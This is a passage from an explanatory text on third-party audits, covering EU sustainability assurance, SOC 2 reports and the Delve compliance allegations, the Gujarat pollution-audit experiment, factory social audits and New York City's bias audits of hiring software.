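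Limited assurance had been the usual choice in the voluntary market for years before the EU required it. The law has ended up requiring the level of assurance that most companies were already buying, though this doesn't show that regulators simply copied the market, since the original directive included plans to go further.

### Did accountants narrow the subject?

Critics of the accounting firms can point out that companies report on more topics than their assurers check. In IFAC's figures for 2023, 98 percent of reporting companies covered all four of the survey's categories: greenhouse gases, other environmental matters, social matters and governance. Among companies that obtained assurance, nearly all had greenhouse gas information checked, but only 78 percent had social information checked and 58 percent governance information. Nearly two-thirds of reasonable assurance engagements covered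 only greenhouse gases.

Accounting methods work well for emissions. If a company's trucks burn 100,000 litres of diesel and each litre produces about 2.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide, they emit about 270 tonnes. The auditor can check the fuel invoices, the conversion factor and the multiplication. Checking whether a company treats its suppliers' workers decently is much harder, and O'Dwyer's study shows that audit training prepared people badly for that sort of question. Power's theory predicts this pattern.

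It is hard to blame accountants for narrow audits, because other providers do them too. IFAC found that companies buying assurance for the first time often hire a non-accountant to check greenhouse gas information, and that non-accountants are more likely to issue several separate reports on emissions for the same company. Clients also choose what to pay for. The broader AA1000AS standard was available throughout, and its use has kept growing in parts of Asia, but a company that pollutes a river has an obvious reason to prefer a check on its fuel bills. Accountants probably made narrow audits look more authoritative, but the evidence doesn't show that companies would have bought broader ones without them.

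Defenders of the accountants say the profession brought independence rules to a market that had few. The survey offers some support for this, since audit firms using ISAE 3000 nearly always applied the accountants' ethics code or an equivalent, and other providers usually did not. ISAE 3000 requires everyone who uses it to follow such rules, so many non-accountants seem to have cited the standard without meeting its conditions, or at least without saying they did.

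A code does not guarantee independence in practice. When an audit firm provided sustainability assurance in 2023, it was also the company's financial auditor 76 percent of the time. This can be efficient, because the firm already knows the business and can deliver both reports together. In the EU, where companies have mostly used their financial auditors, the two reports arrived almost at the same time. In the United States, where other providers dominate, sustainability assurance for 2024 came 124 days after the financial audit on average. But a firm that does both jobs has more to lose by annoying the client, because it could lose two contracts instead of one.

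The comparability argument is weaker so far. Two ISAE 3000 reports follow the same general rules and use similar wording, but one may cover only emissions from a head office while the other covers emissions, injuries and wages across a supply chain. The depth of limited assurance also varies widely. ISSA 5000 should make practitioners' work more consistent, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing a narrow scope.

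European law requires a company that falls under the directive to obtain an assurance opinion on its whole sustainability statement, and official European reporting standards set the criteria. The clothing company could no longer ask for a check on its emissions alone. Its auditor would have to consider whether the statement should have mentioned the river, though only at the level of limited assurance.

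## Cloud services: from SAS 70 to SOC 2

No general American law requires a cloud company to hire a security auditor, but large customers often insist on it. A hospital that keeps patient records on another company's computers can't easily inspect those computers, so it asks for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the provider's controls. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive who has written about these audits since 2010, says in *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox* that so many providers now have a report that it no longer sets a company apart.

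SOC 2 is therefore a de facto standard. It grew out of an older report that accountants had designed for a different purpose.

### A report from one auditor to another

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70 (SAS 70) in 1992. If a retailer pays another company to run its payroll, the retailer's auditor needs to know whether that company calculates wages correctly, because wages are a large item in the retailer's accounts. If every customer's auditor visited, a payroll company with 500 customers would face 500 visits. Rechecking large numbers of payments by hand would be expensive, as ISACA's *Understanding the New SOC Reports* (2011) points out. Under SAS 70, the payroll company could hire one auditor to examine and report on its controls, and the auditors of all 500 customers could rely on that report.

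SAS 70 had no prescribed criteria. The payroll company's managers decided which controls the auditor would examine, and according to ISACA the auditor was forbidden to choose them. Managers could easily overlook an important control, but the report's intended readers were other auditors, who had the training to notice a gap and could do extra work to fill it.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made SAS 70 reports much more common because it required managers to assess their company's internal control, including any part they had handed to a supplier. A retailer's managers, for example, needed evidence about the controls at its payroll company, and a SAS 70 report was the obvious thing to ask for.

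Companies then began to use SAS 70 reports for many other purposes, although SAS 70 was specifically meant for controls over financial reporting. According to ISACA, security was the main worry among prospective customers of data centres, cloud companies and banks, and a SAS 70 report helped to settle it. A hospital that had outsourced its pharmacy might also want a report as evidence that patients' details would stay private.

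### "SAS 70 certified"

By the late 2000s, suppliers were advertising themselves as "SAS 70 certified", although SAS 70 was neither a certification nor a security standard. Zeltser noted at the time that the research company Gartner called this use of the reports "deceptive and harmful". Gartner analyst Jay Heiser said a SAS 70 report proved only that an auditing firm agreed that the supplier was performing the controls it had paid the firm to evaluate.

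For example, a cloud company could have chosen controls over its invoices and the locks on its data centre, and left out any control over which employees could read customers' files. If the chosen controls worked, the auditor could truthfully give a clean opinion. A customer's financial auditor would have known that this opinion had little to do with confidentiality, but the customer's purchasing department might not have.

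Prospective customers often could not read a supplier's report. Zeltser's article reports that AICPA guidelines let a supplier share its report only with existing customers, so a supplier that followed them could advertise the report to prospects but not show it to them. Others ignored the restriction. ISACA says that many large companies posted their reports online as a "seal of approval". In either case, the report worked much like a privacy seal.

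Accountants were already selling a more suitable audit, the AICPA-sponsored SysTrust, which had predefined criteria for security, confidentiality and related matters. Zeltser suggested it to cloud customers in 2010, but buyers kept asking for SAS 70, probably because Sarbanes-Oxley had already made it familiar to their finance departments.

### SOC 1, SOC 2 and SOC 3

The AICPA replaced SAS 70 in 2010 and 2011 with three SOC reports. SOC originally stood for Service Organization Controls and now stands for System and Organization Controls.

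| Report | Subject | Intended readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SOC 1 | Controls that affect customers' financial statements | The supplier's managers, its customers and their auditors |
| SOC 2 | Controls over security and related matters, with the auditor's tests and their results | Customers, regulators, business partners and others who can understand the detail |
| SOC 3 | The same matters as SOC 2, in a short version | Anyone |

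SOC 1 continued the original job of SAS 70. SOC 2 took over the job that the market had given it, using criteria that accountants had developed for SysTrust and for the WebTrust seal. These "trust services criteria" fall into five categories:

- security, or protection against unauthorised access and damage;
- availability, or whether customers can use the system when the supplier has promised they can;
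- processing integrity, or whether the system processes data completely, accurately and on time;
- confidentiality, or protection of information that the supplier has agreed to keep secret;
- privacy, or proper handling of personal information.

SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports each come in two types. For a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses whether the controls are suitably designed as of a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often several months or a year. Managers must state in writing that the description of the system is fair and the controls are suitable, and the auditor includes this statement in the report. SAS 70 did not require managers to make such a statement.

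Suppliers advertised SOC 2, even though the AICPA intended only SOC 3 for general distribution.

### One control, from criterion to exception

Suppose the vendor of ClaimSort, the claims-sorting model described earlier, wants to sell it to another insurer. The insurer would send ClaimSort its customers' medical details, so it asks for a SOC 2 report. The vendor hires an accounting firm to prepare a Type 2 report on security for all of 2026. During that year, 40 of the vendor's employees leave.

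| Step | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Criterion | The company removes people's access when they are no longer authorised to have it |
| Point of focus | The company promptly cuts off remote employees who leave |
| Control | IT staff disable a leaver's accounts within 24 hours of the last working day |
| Test | The auditor selects 15 of the 40 leavers and compares each one's last day with the time recorded in the login system |
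| Result | Two exceptions: staff disabled one account after 9 days and another after 31 |
| Management's response | Nobody used either account after the employee left, and the personnel system now disables accounts automatically |

The AICPA supplies the criterion and the point of focus, the vendor writes the control, and the auditor designs the test. A point of focus suggests what might matter in meeting a criterion. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* describes an October 2022 addition that resembles the one in the example. A vendor's controls do not have to address every point of focus. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that the vendor and the auditor work out whether the controls meet the criteria in all material respects.

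Before choosing the 15 leavers, the auditor should compare the list of 40 with another source, such as payroll records. If the personnel department forgot to record a departure, that person's account is especially likely to still be open, and a sample from the list would miss it.

The two exceptions do not automatically lead to a qualified opinion. If employees could log in only from a company laptop, and the vendor collected every laptop on each employee's last day, the auditor might decide that the vendor had met the criterion anyway. The report would then contain a clean opinion, with the exceptions listed further back among the test results, and an insurer that reads only the opinion would not learn about them. If nothing else had kept former employees out, the auditor might qualify the opinion.

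Sample size matters too. Suppose the vendor was late with 5 of the 40 leavers. A random sample of 15 would include at least one of them about 92 percent of the time, but an auditor who checked a single leaver would have only a 12.5 percent chance of finding a problem. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a guide for companies that read SOC 2 reports, warns against this "test of one". It also tells readers to be wary if the auditor mostly asked staff whether a control worked. KPMG competes with the cheaper firms it warns about, but the arithmetic supports its warning about testing a single case.

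### What the client still chooses

The ClaimSort vendor can choose the auditor, the months to be tested, its own controls, which of the five categories the audit covers, and which products and offices count as "the system". It could define the system as the servers that run ClaimSort and leave out the office where support staff open customers' claims to answer questions. Zeltser says companies have an incentive to leave out their weakest processes and to choose an audit period that avoids months they know were bad.

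The insurer can discover some of this by reading the report. The auditor must identify the system and the period covered, much as a Common Criteria security target identifies the configuration a laboratory examined. But the insurer has to compare that description with the services it plans to buy. If its purchasing form only records whether the vendor has a SOC 2 report, the insurer won't notice the narrow scope.

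SOC 2 was still an improvement on SAS 70. A vendor that includes security in its report must address all of the AICPA's security criteria, so it can't get a clean opinion by leaving out access to customers' files within the system it has described. Facebook, by comparison, had been able to choose the criteria for its own privacy assessments. A vendor using SOC 2 can still largely choose which parts of its business the auditor sees.

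### The Cloud Security Alliance and FedRAMP

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit coalition of technology companies and auditors, endorsed Type 2 SOC 2 reports in 2013. It said they would probably meet the needs of most cloud users, provided auditors added the criteria in the alliance's Cloud Controls Matrix. Journal of Accountancy's *Cloud Security Alliance endorses AICPA SOC report* (2013) lists the alliance's reasons. SOC 2 used a mature attestation standard, it allowed auditors to add the extra criteria immediately and could change as technology changed, and its description of the auditor's tests closely resembled the SAS 70 format, which would help the market accept it.

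That last reason suggests that SOC 2's success depended heavily on its resemblance to the SAS 70 report it replaced. SysTrust already had similar criteria but had not become the usual choice. SOC 2 put such criteria into a form that customers' finance departments and auditors recognised.

The endorsement was not independent. The alliance's members included Ernst & Young, Deloitte and PwC, which could expect to earn fees from SOC 2 work. The AICPA was an affiliate member and had collaborated closely on the position paper. But the alliance also included Google and Microsoft, cloud providers that would be paying for such audits, so the paper did not represent only auditors' interests. Its condition about extra criteria seems to have had less influence than the endorsement, since buyers commonly ask for "a SOC 2" without asking that it include the alliance's matrix.

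In 2011 the US government created a separate programme for its own cloud purchases, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which Congress wrote into law in 2022. The government selects the required controls from a catalogue published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and requires more of them where a breach would do more harm. In the traditional process, an accredited assessor tests the controls and a federal official decides whether to authorise the service. The provider must then keep reporting on its security. In 2025 the programme began testing a faster process, called 20x, that relies more on automated checks.

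A FedRAMP provider generally hires and pays its assessor, as a SOC 2 client does. But the government, which will rely on the result, sets the minimum controls and makes its own decision after reading the evidence. In this respect FedRAMP is closer to the Orange Book than to SOC 2, although the Orange Book also produced paperwork exercises.

### Automation and the price of a report

A company preparing for its first SOC 2 audit used to spend much of its time writing policies, taking screenshots of security settings and searching for records that someone had approved each software change. Compliance-automation platforms took over part of this work. They connect to a client's cloud accounts, collect evidence, check hundreds of technical settings and supply template policies. A platform can build a connection to a popular cloud service once and sell it to thousands of clients.

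Zeltser says that platforms such as Vanta and Drata opened SOC 2 to startups that could not previously afford it, and that this sped up its spread. *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement* (Underhill, 2026) says that enterprise buyers increasingly rely on the reports when they choose suppliers. The platforms use this demand to advertise to startups. During New York Tech Week in 2026, the vendor Scytale put up billboards and sent out a truck with an LED screen to tell founders that a prospective customer had just asked for SOC 2 and they did not have it (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals*).

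Automating evidence collection ought to be good for security, since an auditor who spends less time collecting screenshots can spend more on difficult questions. A platform can also check a setting every day, whereas an auditor might check it once. But KPMG points out that these tools check only the systems connected to them. A tool may confirm that every database it monitors is encrypted and miss one that nobody connected. In the ClaimSort example, a platform could report that the vendor had disabled every leaver's main login while a former engineer still had a separate password for the server that stored the claims.

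A client could also take the saving as a lower price, and auditors then had to compete on price and speed. For example, an auditor that charges $5,000 and needs $200 an hour to cover its costs can spend 25 hours on the engagement. If the client has 60 controls, that allows 25 minutes for each, with no time left to write the report. Such an auditor has a strong reason to accept the platform's evidence and use the same tests for every client. Zeltser says auditors who work quickly and keep clients satisfied win repeat business at the expense of rigour.

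Auditors now also need to please the platforms that send them clients. Many startups have never bought an audit and ask the platform to recommend a firm. An audit firm that gets 200 clients through one platform could lose most of them if the platform stopped recommending it, perhaps because its audits took too long. KPMG cites a Journal of Accountancy article that names undue influence and self-interest as the most common threats to independence when auditors have business arrangements with these platforms.

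### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a San Francisco startup founded in 2023, said that its platform could make companies compliant in days instead of months. It raised $32 million in July 2025. That December, an anonymous sender emailed hundreds of its clients to say that Delve had exposed confidential audit reports through a publicly accessible spreadsheet, and that the reports were fraudulent. Delve's chief executive confirmed the leak but told clients that it did not affect the validity of their reports, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

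In *Delve*, published in March 2026, an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of these clients alleged, among other things, that the company fabricated evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and sent clients to audit firms that signed whatever it gave them (DeepDelver 2026). The writer also alleged that more than 99 percent of clients had gone through one of two audit firms in the previous six months.

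An analysis of the leaked material found nearly identical standard wording, including the same grammatical errors, in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. All 259 Type 2 reports contained the same auditor's conclusions, word for word, including a sentence with a missing word. These figures come from *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), an article by IANS, which advises security executives.

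Delve denied the allegations. It said that it does not issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that what its critics called pre-filled evidence was a set of standard templates. It also said that customers could choose their own auditors and that the firms in its network were widely used.

The repeated wording is weaker evidence than it seems. Accounting firms use standard language for their opinions, so 259 clean conclusions from a couple of firms would look much alike even if the auditors had worked hard on every one. A shared mistake shows that the reports came from a common template, but not that nobody tested the controls. Identical sample sizes and test results at companies with very different systems would be stronger evidence of that.

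Two other allegations are more serious. DeepDelver said that some conclusions existed before the examination period ended, and that reports described controls as effective when evidence about access reviews, logging or incident response was missing. In a genuine Type 2 audit, the auditor can't reach a conclusion before the period ends, because the controls might still stop working. Dated drafts and the auditors' working papers could help settle both allegations.

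DeepDelver's account of being a client is useful partly because it also embarrasses the client. The platform offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, ten default risks for the risk assessment, and a public web page of security measures that was complete before the company had done any work. DeepDelver's employer knew its new policies described measures it didn't have, but adopted them because rewriting them would have taken a week. If this is accurate, the company knowingly took part in checkbox compliance to get a document its customers wanted.

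The price should have made it suspicious as well. According to DeepDelver, Delve first offered $15,000, then dropped to $6,000 when the company mentioned a competitor. The lower price also covered certification to the information security standard ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if all $6,000 had gone to the testers, they would have earned only $30 an hour. But a well-funded startup might sell at a loss to win clients, so the price alone proves nothing about the audits.

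DeepDelver is anonymous and may have motives that readers can't see. Delve's chief executive called the source a hacker rather than a whistleblower, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*. In a statement on 4 April, Delve said that cybersecurity and forensic investigations had kept it from commenting earlier. Delve also parted ways with Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed it, according to Infinity Compliance.

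The allegations appear to be untested in court. WeMoral says that a class action followed the scandal, but the one that Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* describes is against a different company, Mercor, which supplies data to AI developers. Lisa Gill filed that suit in a federal court in California on 1 April 2026, accusing Mercor of failing to maintain basic protections for its contract workers' personal information. By early December 2026 there seemed to be no public report of criminal charges against Delve or of a ruling on whether its clients' reports were valid, though authorities do not always announce ongoing investigations.

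### The AICPA's peer reviews

The AICPA had begun to warn its members before DeepDelver's article appeared. In February 2026 its magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, reported accountants' concerns that promises of "fast and easy" SOC reports threatened their credibility. Further warnings followed in April about auditors' ties to platforms and suspiciously quick engagements. The AICPA's ethics committee also clarified its independence rules for attestation work, effective 15 June.

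The AICPA's main tool for checking auditors is peer review, in which one accounting firm examines another's work. According to Rubbinaccio's *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2026), the reviewer examines a selection of engagements and the firm's quality control system, then gives a rating of pass, pass with deficiencies, or fail. A firm ordinarily has its first review within 18 months of enrolling and another about every three years. A firm that enrolled in January 2027 could therefore issue SOC 2 reports until the middle of 2028 before its first review.

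In May 2026 the AICPA told peer reviewers how to look for copied audits. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* says that examining a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. Reviewers should ask how a firm uses automation platforms, whether its timetables are reasonable and whether it adapts its work to each client. If they see warning signs, they may compare several engagements, often about five, from different partners, both with each other and with the previous year's reports. Engagements with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests do not meet professional standards. A firm that produces them may have to change its quality controls or pay an outsider to review its work.

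This fixes a weakness, because a peer reviewer can now deliberately compare reports side by side. A template report can look perfectly good on its own, and a customer normally sees only one report from each supplier. Hundreds of Delve clients' reports could be compared only because of the leaked spreadsheet.

A review of five reports is more likely to detect widespread copying than occasional copying. If a firm based half of its reports on one template, five chosen at random would include at least two copies about 81 percent of the time. If it copied only a tenth of them, perhaps those for clients in the most hurry, the chance would be about 8 percent. Choosing engagements with unusually short timetables should work better than random selection.

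From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to identify scheduled peer reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work, contact the lead reviewers early and help them choose engagements. Some reviews also undergo "enhanced oversight", in which a subject specialist checks the reviewer's conclusions on a particular engagement. The Journal of Accountancy says this oversight has improved the performance of firms and reviewers since the mid-2010s, but it gives no figures, and the AICPA owns the journal and runs the programme.

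Rubbinaccio compiled the peer review records of 261 firms that perform SOC 2 audits, as of March 2026.

| Latest peer review | Firms |
| --- | --- |
| Clean pass, made public | 193 |
| Completed, result not made public | 31 |
| Accepted more than three years earlier | 17 |
| Never reviewed | 9 |
| Pass with deficiencies | 7 |
| Fail | 4 |

Rubbinaccio works for Secureframe, an automation platform that recommends auditors to its clients, and presents the numbers as a reason to choose auditors carefully. The numbers can also be read as reassuring, since 95 percent of the 204 firms with a fairly recent public result passed cleanly, compared with 85 percent of all accounting firms that had published a rating. But firms can usually keep a bad result private. These reviews also came before the AICPA told reviewers that one SOC 2 file was often too few, so a firm that had used the same tests for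 every client could have passed.

Zeltser does not know of any firm that has been disciplined over a lax SOC 2 examination. No single SOC 2 customer has the power over auditors that Mozilla used against EY Hong Kong. Each customer can refuse reports from a firm it distrusts, but thousands of customers decide separately, so the firm can keep working for suppliers to the others.

### The proposed criteria

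In October 2026 the AICPA proposed a revision of the trust services criteria. It would merge overlapping criteria, drop some that are no longer needed and add requirements in areas that need more attention, according to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026). New points of focus would cover AI, including how companies manage training data, monitor their models and deal with "data poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. These would be directly relevant to ClaimSort, but the vendor would not necessarily need a control for each one because they are only points of focus.

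The AICPA is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the revision, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though auditors may adopt them earlier. In November the AICPA also proposed changes to its criteria for describing a client's system in a SOC 2 report, as O'Bannon (2026) reports in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*. Customers can use that description to find out which products and offices the audit covered. Better descriptions would help customers who read the report spot a narrow scope.

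## A field experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

A SOC 2 client chooses and pays its auditor, as do most of the audited organisations described so far. TRUSTe depended on fees from the websites it certified, and software vendors paid the laboratories that tested their products. None of these cases had a comparison group, so they can't show how much the payments contributed to lenient audits, though they look like an obvious cause.

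*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state. The four economists worked with the state's pollution regulator and randomly chose which plants would stop hiring their own auditors.

### How plants bought audits

Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant in the study hired a private firm certified by the board. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and sent its report to the plant and the board.

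The rules were strict on paper. The board recertified audit teams every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Auditors could lose their certificates for filing false reports, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost the auditor about 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors were probably skipping measurements. The board considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry went to court to end the audits, arguing that the board did nothing with them, and lost.

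### The new terms

The study covered all 473 plants that appeared to need such an audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, 240 plants kept the ordinary arrangement and 233 came under new terms:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit;
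- staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Auditors knew that each visit had a one in five chance of being re-checked. An auditor with five plants makes 15 visits a year, so if the colleges picked visits independently, the chance of avoiding every re-check in a year would be 0.8^15, or about 3.5 percent.

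Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked some of the plants that were under the ordinary arrangement, without warning their auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements, taken at the same spot soon afterwards.

### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The first two rows of the table count readings between 75 and 100 percent of that limit. The last two rows combine all the air and water pollutants, and their values are approximations calculated from the study's regression results.

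| Share of readings | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Particulates just below the limit, ordinary plants | 73 percent | 19 percent |
| Particulates just below the limit, plants on new terms | 39 percent | 14 percent |
| Any pollutant within its limit, ordinary plants | 85 percent | 56 percent |
| Any pollutant within its limit, plants on new terms | 67 percent | 62 percent |

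A cluster of reports just below a limit doesn't prove fraud, because plants might clean their smoke just enough to comply, or the regulator might have set the limit at a level that most plants could barely meet. But then the re-checks would have clustered there too, and they did not. At the ordinary plants, 59 percent of the re-checks for particulates were above the limit, compared with 7 percent of the auditors' readings. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors made up readings that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

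Across all pollutants, auditors at ordinary plants falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new terms cut such false reports by about 80 percent. The 29 percent figure may not apply to the whole market, because the researchers deliberately favoured ordinary plants whose auditors also worked under the new terms.

That choice also helped test whether the new terms had simply attracted more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working under the new terms. When the researchers compared the firms' reports directly with the re-checks, the estimate was in the same direction but less precise, and could have been due to chance.

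### Less pollution at the dirtiest plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. Plants on the new terms polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Water pollution fell, but air pollution did not change significantly. The estimate depended partly on a few comparison plants with extremely high readings. Capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings roughly halved it, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

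The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions and many remained above the limits. This fits the board's practice of punishing the worst polluters most severely. Closure warnings and orders to cut off utilities made up over 70 percent of its actions when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but under 10 percent for plants over it by a factor of less than 1.5. Accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the board was likely to act on them.

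### One package, one measurable quantity

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered, because every plant on the new terms got all of them. Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, suggest that pay for accuracy and re-checks may each have helped. Reported pollution at plants on the new terms jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when pay for accuracy began. At ordinary plants, auditors reported more accurately if they had recently had a re-check.

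Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes worked only in combination. Without re-checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings. Even with re-checks, auditors known for leniency would win more clients unless they were assigned at random. This argument is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for the combined changes and much weaker evidence that changing who pays would be enough.

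Two years is also a short time. The researchers themselves suggest that the colleges might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that the ordinary arrangement was a disingenuously weak baseline, since some Indian states already assigned independent auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings. The arrangement may be bad, but it is the usual one, so the objection works better as a warning about the size of the effect. Where auditors already charge enough to do the work, there should be fewer invented numbers to eliminate.

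Pollution is also unusually easy to audit. The regulator had already set the limits, and a second team could measure the same chimney with the same equipment. Most of the audits described so far had no limit set by a regulator. A second team could recalculate ClaimSort's error rate, but if the audit covered only English claims, the re-check would also miss errors in other languages. Random assignment and re-checks can make an auditor report honestly against the criteria, but they don't ensure that someone has chosen good criteria.

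Gujarat adopted part of the package. Since March 2015, software has assigned auditors to plants at random and plants have paid a fixed price, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL, the research network behind the study, gives no figures on whether audits across the state became more accurate. It says the experiment cut air and water pollution by 28 percent, which overstates the finding on air. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national environmental audit rules that also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

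### Nearly 17,000 factory audits

Clothing and electronics brands hire "social auditors" to check working conditions at the factories that supply them. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. The auditors looked for violations of the brands' codes of conduct, such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits, and recorded an average of 6.5 per audit.

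| Feature of the audit | Violations recorded |
| --- | --- |
| The factory or its agent paid, not the brand | 0.6 fewer |
| At least one auditor had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 0.35 more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 0.4 more |
| Each extra training course taken by the best-trained auditor | 0.14 more |
| Longest-serving auditor had six years at the company, not two | 0.6 more |

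The benefit of experience levelled off after about six years. Graduate degrees made no clear difference, nor did whether a team was mixed or all-female.

The payment result, about 8 percent fewer violations, is in the same direction as the Gujarat experiment's findings. It may also help isolate the effect of payment, because most factories probably had little chance to shop for a lenient auditor. The brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, and the same company did every audit.

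But this evidence is correlational, since nobody randomly assigned who paid for an audit or which team carried it out. Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory, which removes lasting differences between factories, such as industry. They also adjusted for the year and for how many audits the factory had already had. Other changes within a factory could still affect the results. For example, a brand might pay for audits while it is worried about a supplier, then pass the bill to the supplier once conditions improve. The audits that the supplier pays for would then find fewer violations even if every auditor was equally strict. The researchers' interviews suggested that brands did not decide this way, and the auditing company said it assigned staff by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader. Even so, the researchers accept that they can't rule out such hidden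 factors, and they call for randomised experiments.

Nobody re-checked the factories either, so unlike in Gujarat, the researchers don't know when an auditor's reading was wrong. They know only how many violations the auditors recorded, and a low count could mean a lenient auditor or a better factory.

### Expertise and reputation

Several managers at auditing firms told Short and colleagues that sending the same auditor back to a factory could save time, because the auditor already knew the place and its staff. An auditor who knows a factory might also notice more.

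The factory data give little support to the idea that auditors who return to a factory find more violations. Auditors with more years in the job recorded more, which suggests that general experience helps, but teams with a returning member recorded 4 percent fewer. That difference is small, though, and a returning auditor might have already persuaded the factory to fix some problems.

The case for long relationships is probably stronger in complicated audits, such as those of a large company's accounts, which a new auditor needs months to learn. Duflo and colleagues suggest that an outside body could assign the auditor for several years in these cases. The auditor would have time to learn, and the client still couldn't fire it over an unfavorable report.

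Reputation is another possible defence of letting clients choose their auditors. If readers know which auditors are honest, a clean report from one of them is worth more, and good companies should be willing to pay for it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) looked for this effect in *What Does Reputation Buy?* by measuring the accuracy of 17 auditors at the ordinary plants in Gujarat.

They found some support for it. A few auditors were accurate, and they seemed to earn more, both from audits and from the consulting that many of them also sold to plants. An auditor at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned about 12 percent more per audit than one at the 25th, but with only 17 auditors this could easily be chance. The more accurate auditor's clients were also about 22 percent less likely to face a costly penalty from the regulator, and this result was statistically stronger.

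The researchers' best explanation is that cleaner plants hired accurate auditors to show the regulator that they had little to hide. This fits poorly with the results for plants on the new terms. A lottery assigned their auditors, so they could not have chosen accurate ones to impress the regulator, yet the link between accurate auditors and fewer penalties was about as strong among them.

Reputation did not ensure honest audits. Fifteen of the 17 auditors reported less pollution on average than the re-checks found, seven of them by a statistically significant margin. The head of the pollution board said the board knew which auditors were good and which were bad, but it had certified both.

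## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

Gujarat required audits that measured pollution against legal limits. New York City requires audits of some of the software employers use to screen job applicants, but it has set no limit on how unequal the results may be.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" of the tool within the past year. Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. Penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

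### The impact ratio

The law describes a bias audit only as an impartial evaluation that must at least test whether a tool affects people differently by sex, race or ethnicity. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, supplied the arithmetic in a short rule in April 2023. The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward. Then:

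impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group.

If 300 men apply and 150 move forward, their rate is 50 percent. If 200 women apply and 84 move forward, their rate is 42 percent. The impact ratio for women is 0.42 / 0.50, or 0.84, and for men it is 1.

The auditor calculates ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for each combination of them. The city's rule includes an example with 2,571 applicants and 14 combinations, five of which appear here.

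| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2 percent | 1.00 |
| White women | 385 | 197 | 51.2 percent | 0.98 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0 percent | 0.81 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7 percent | 0.88 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2 percent | 0.79 |

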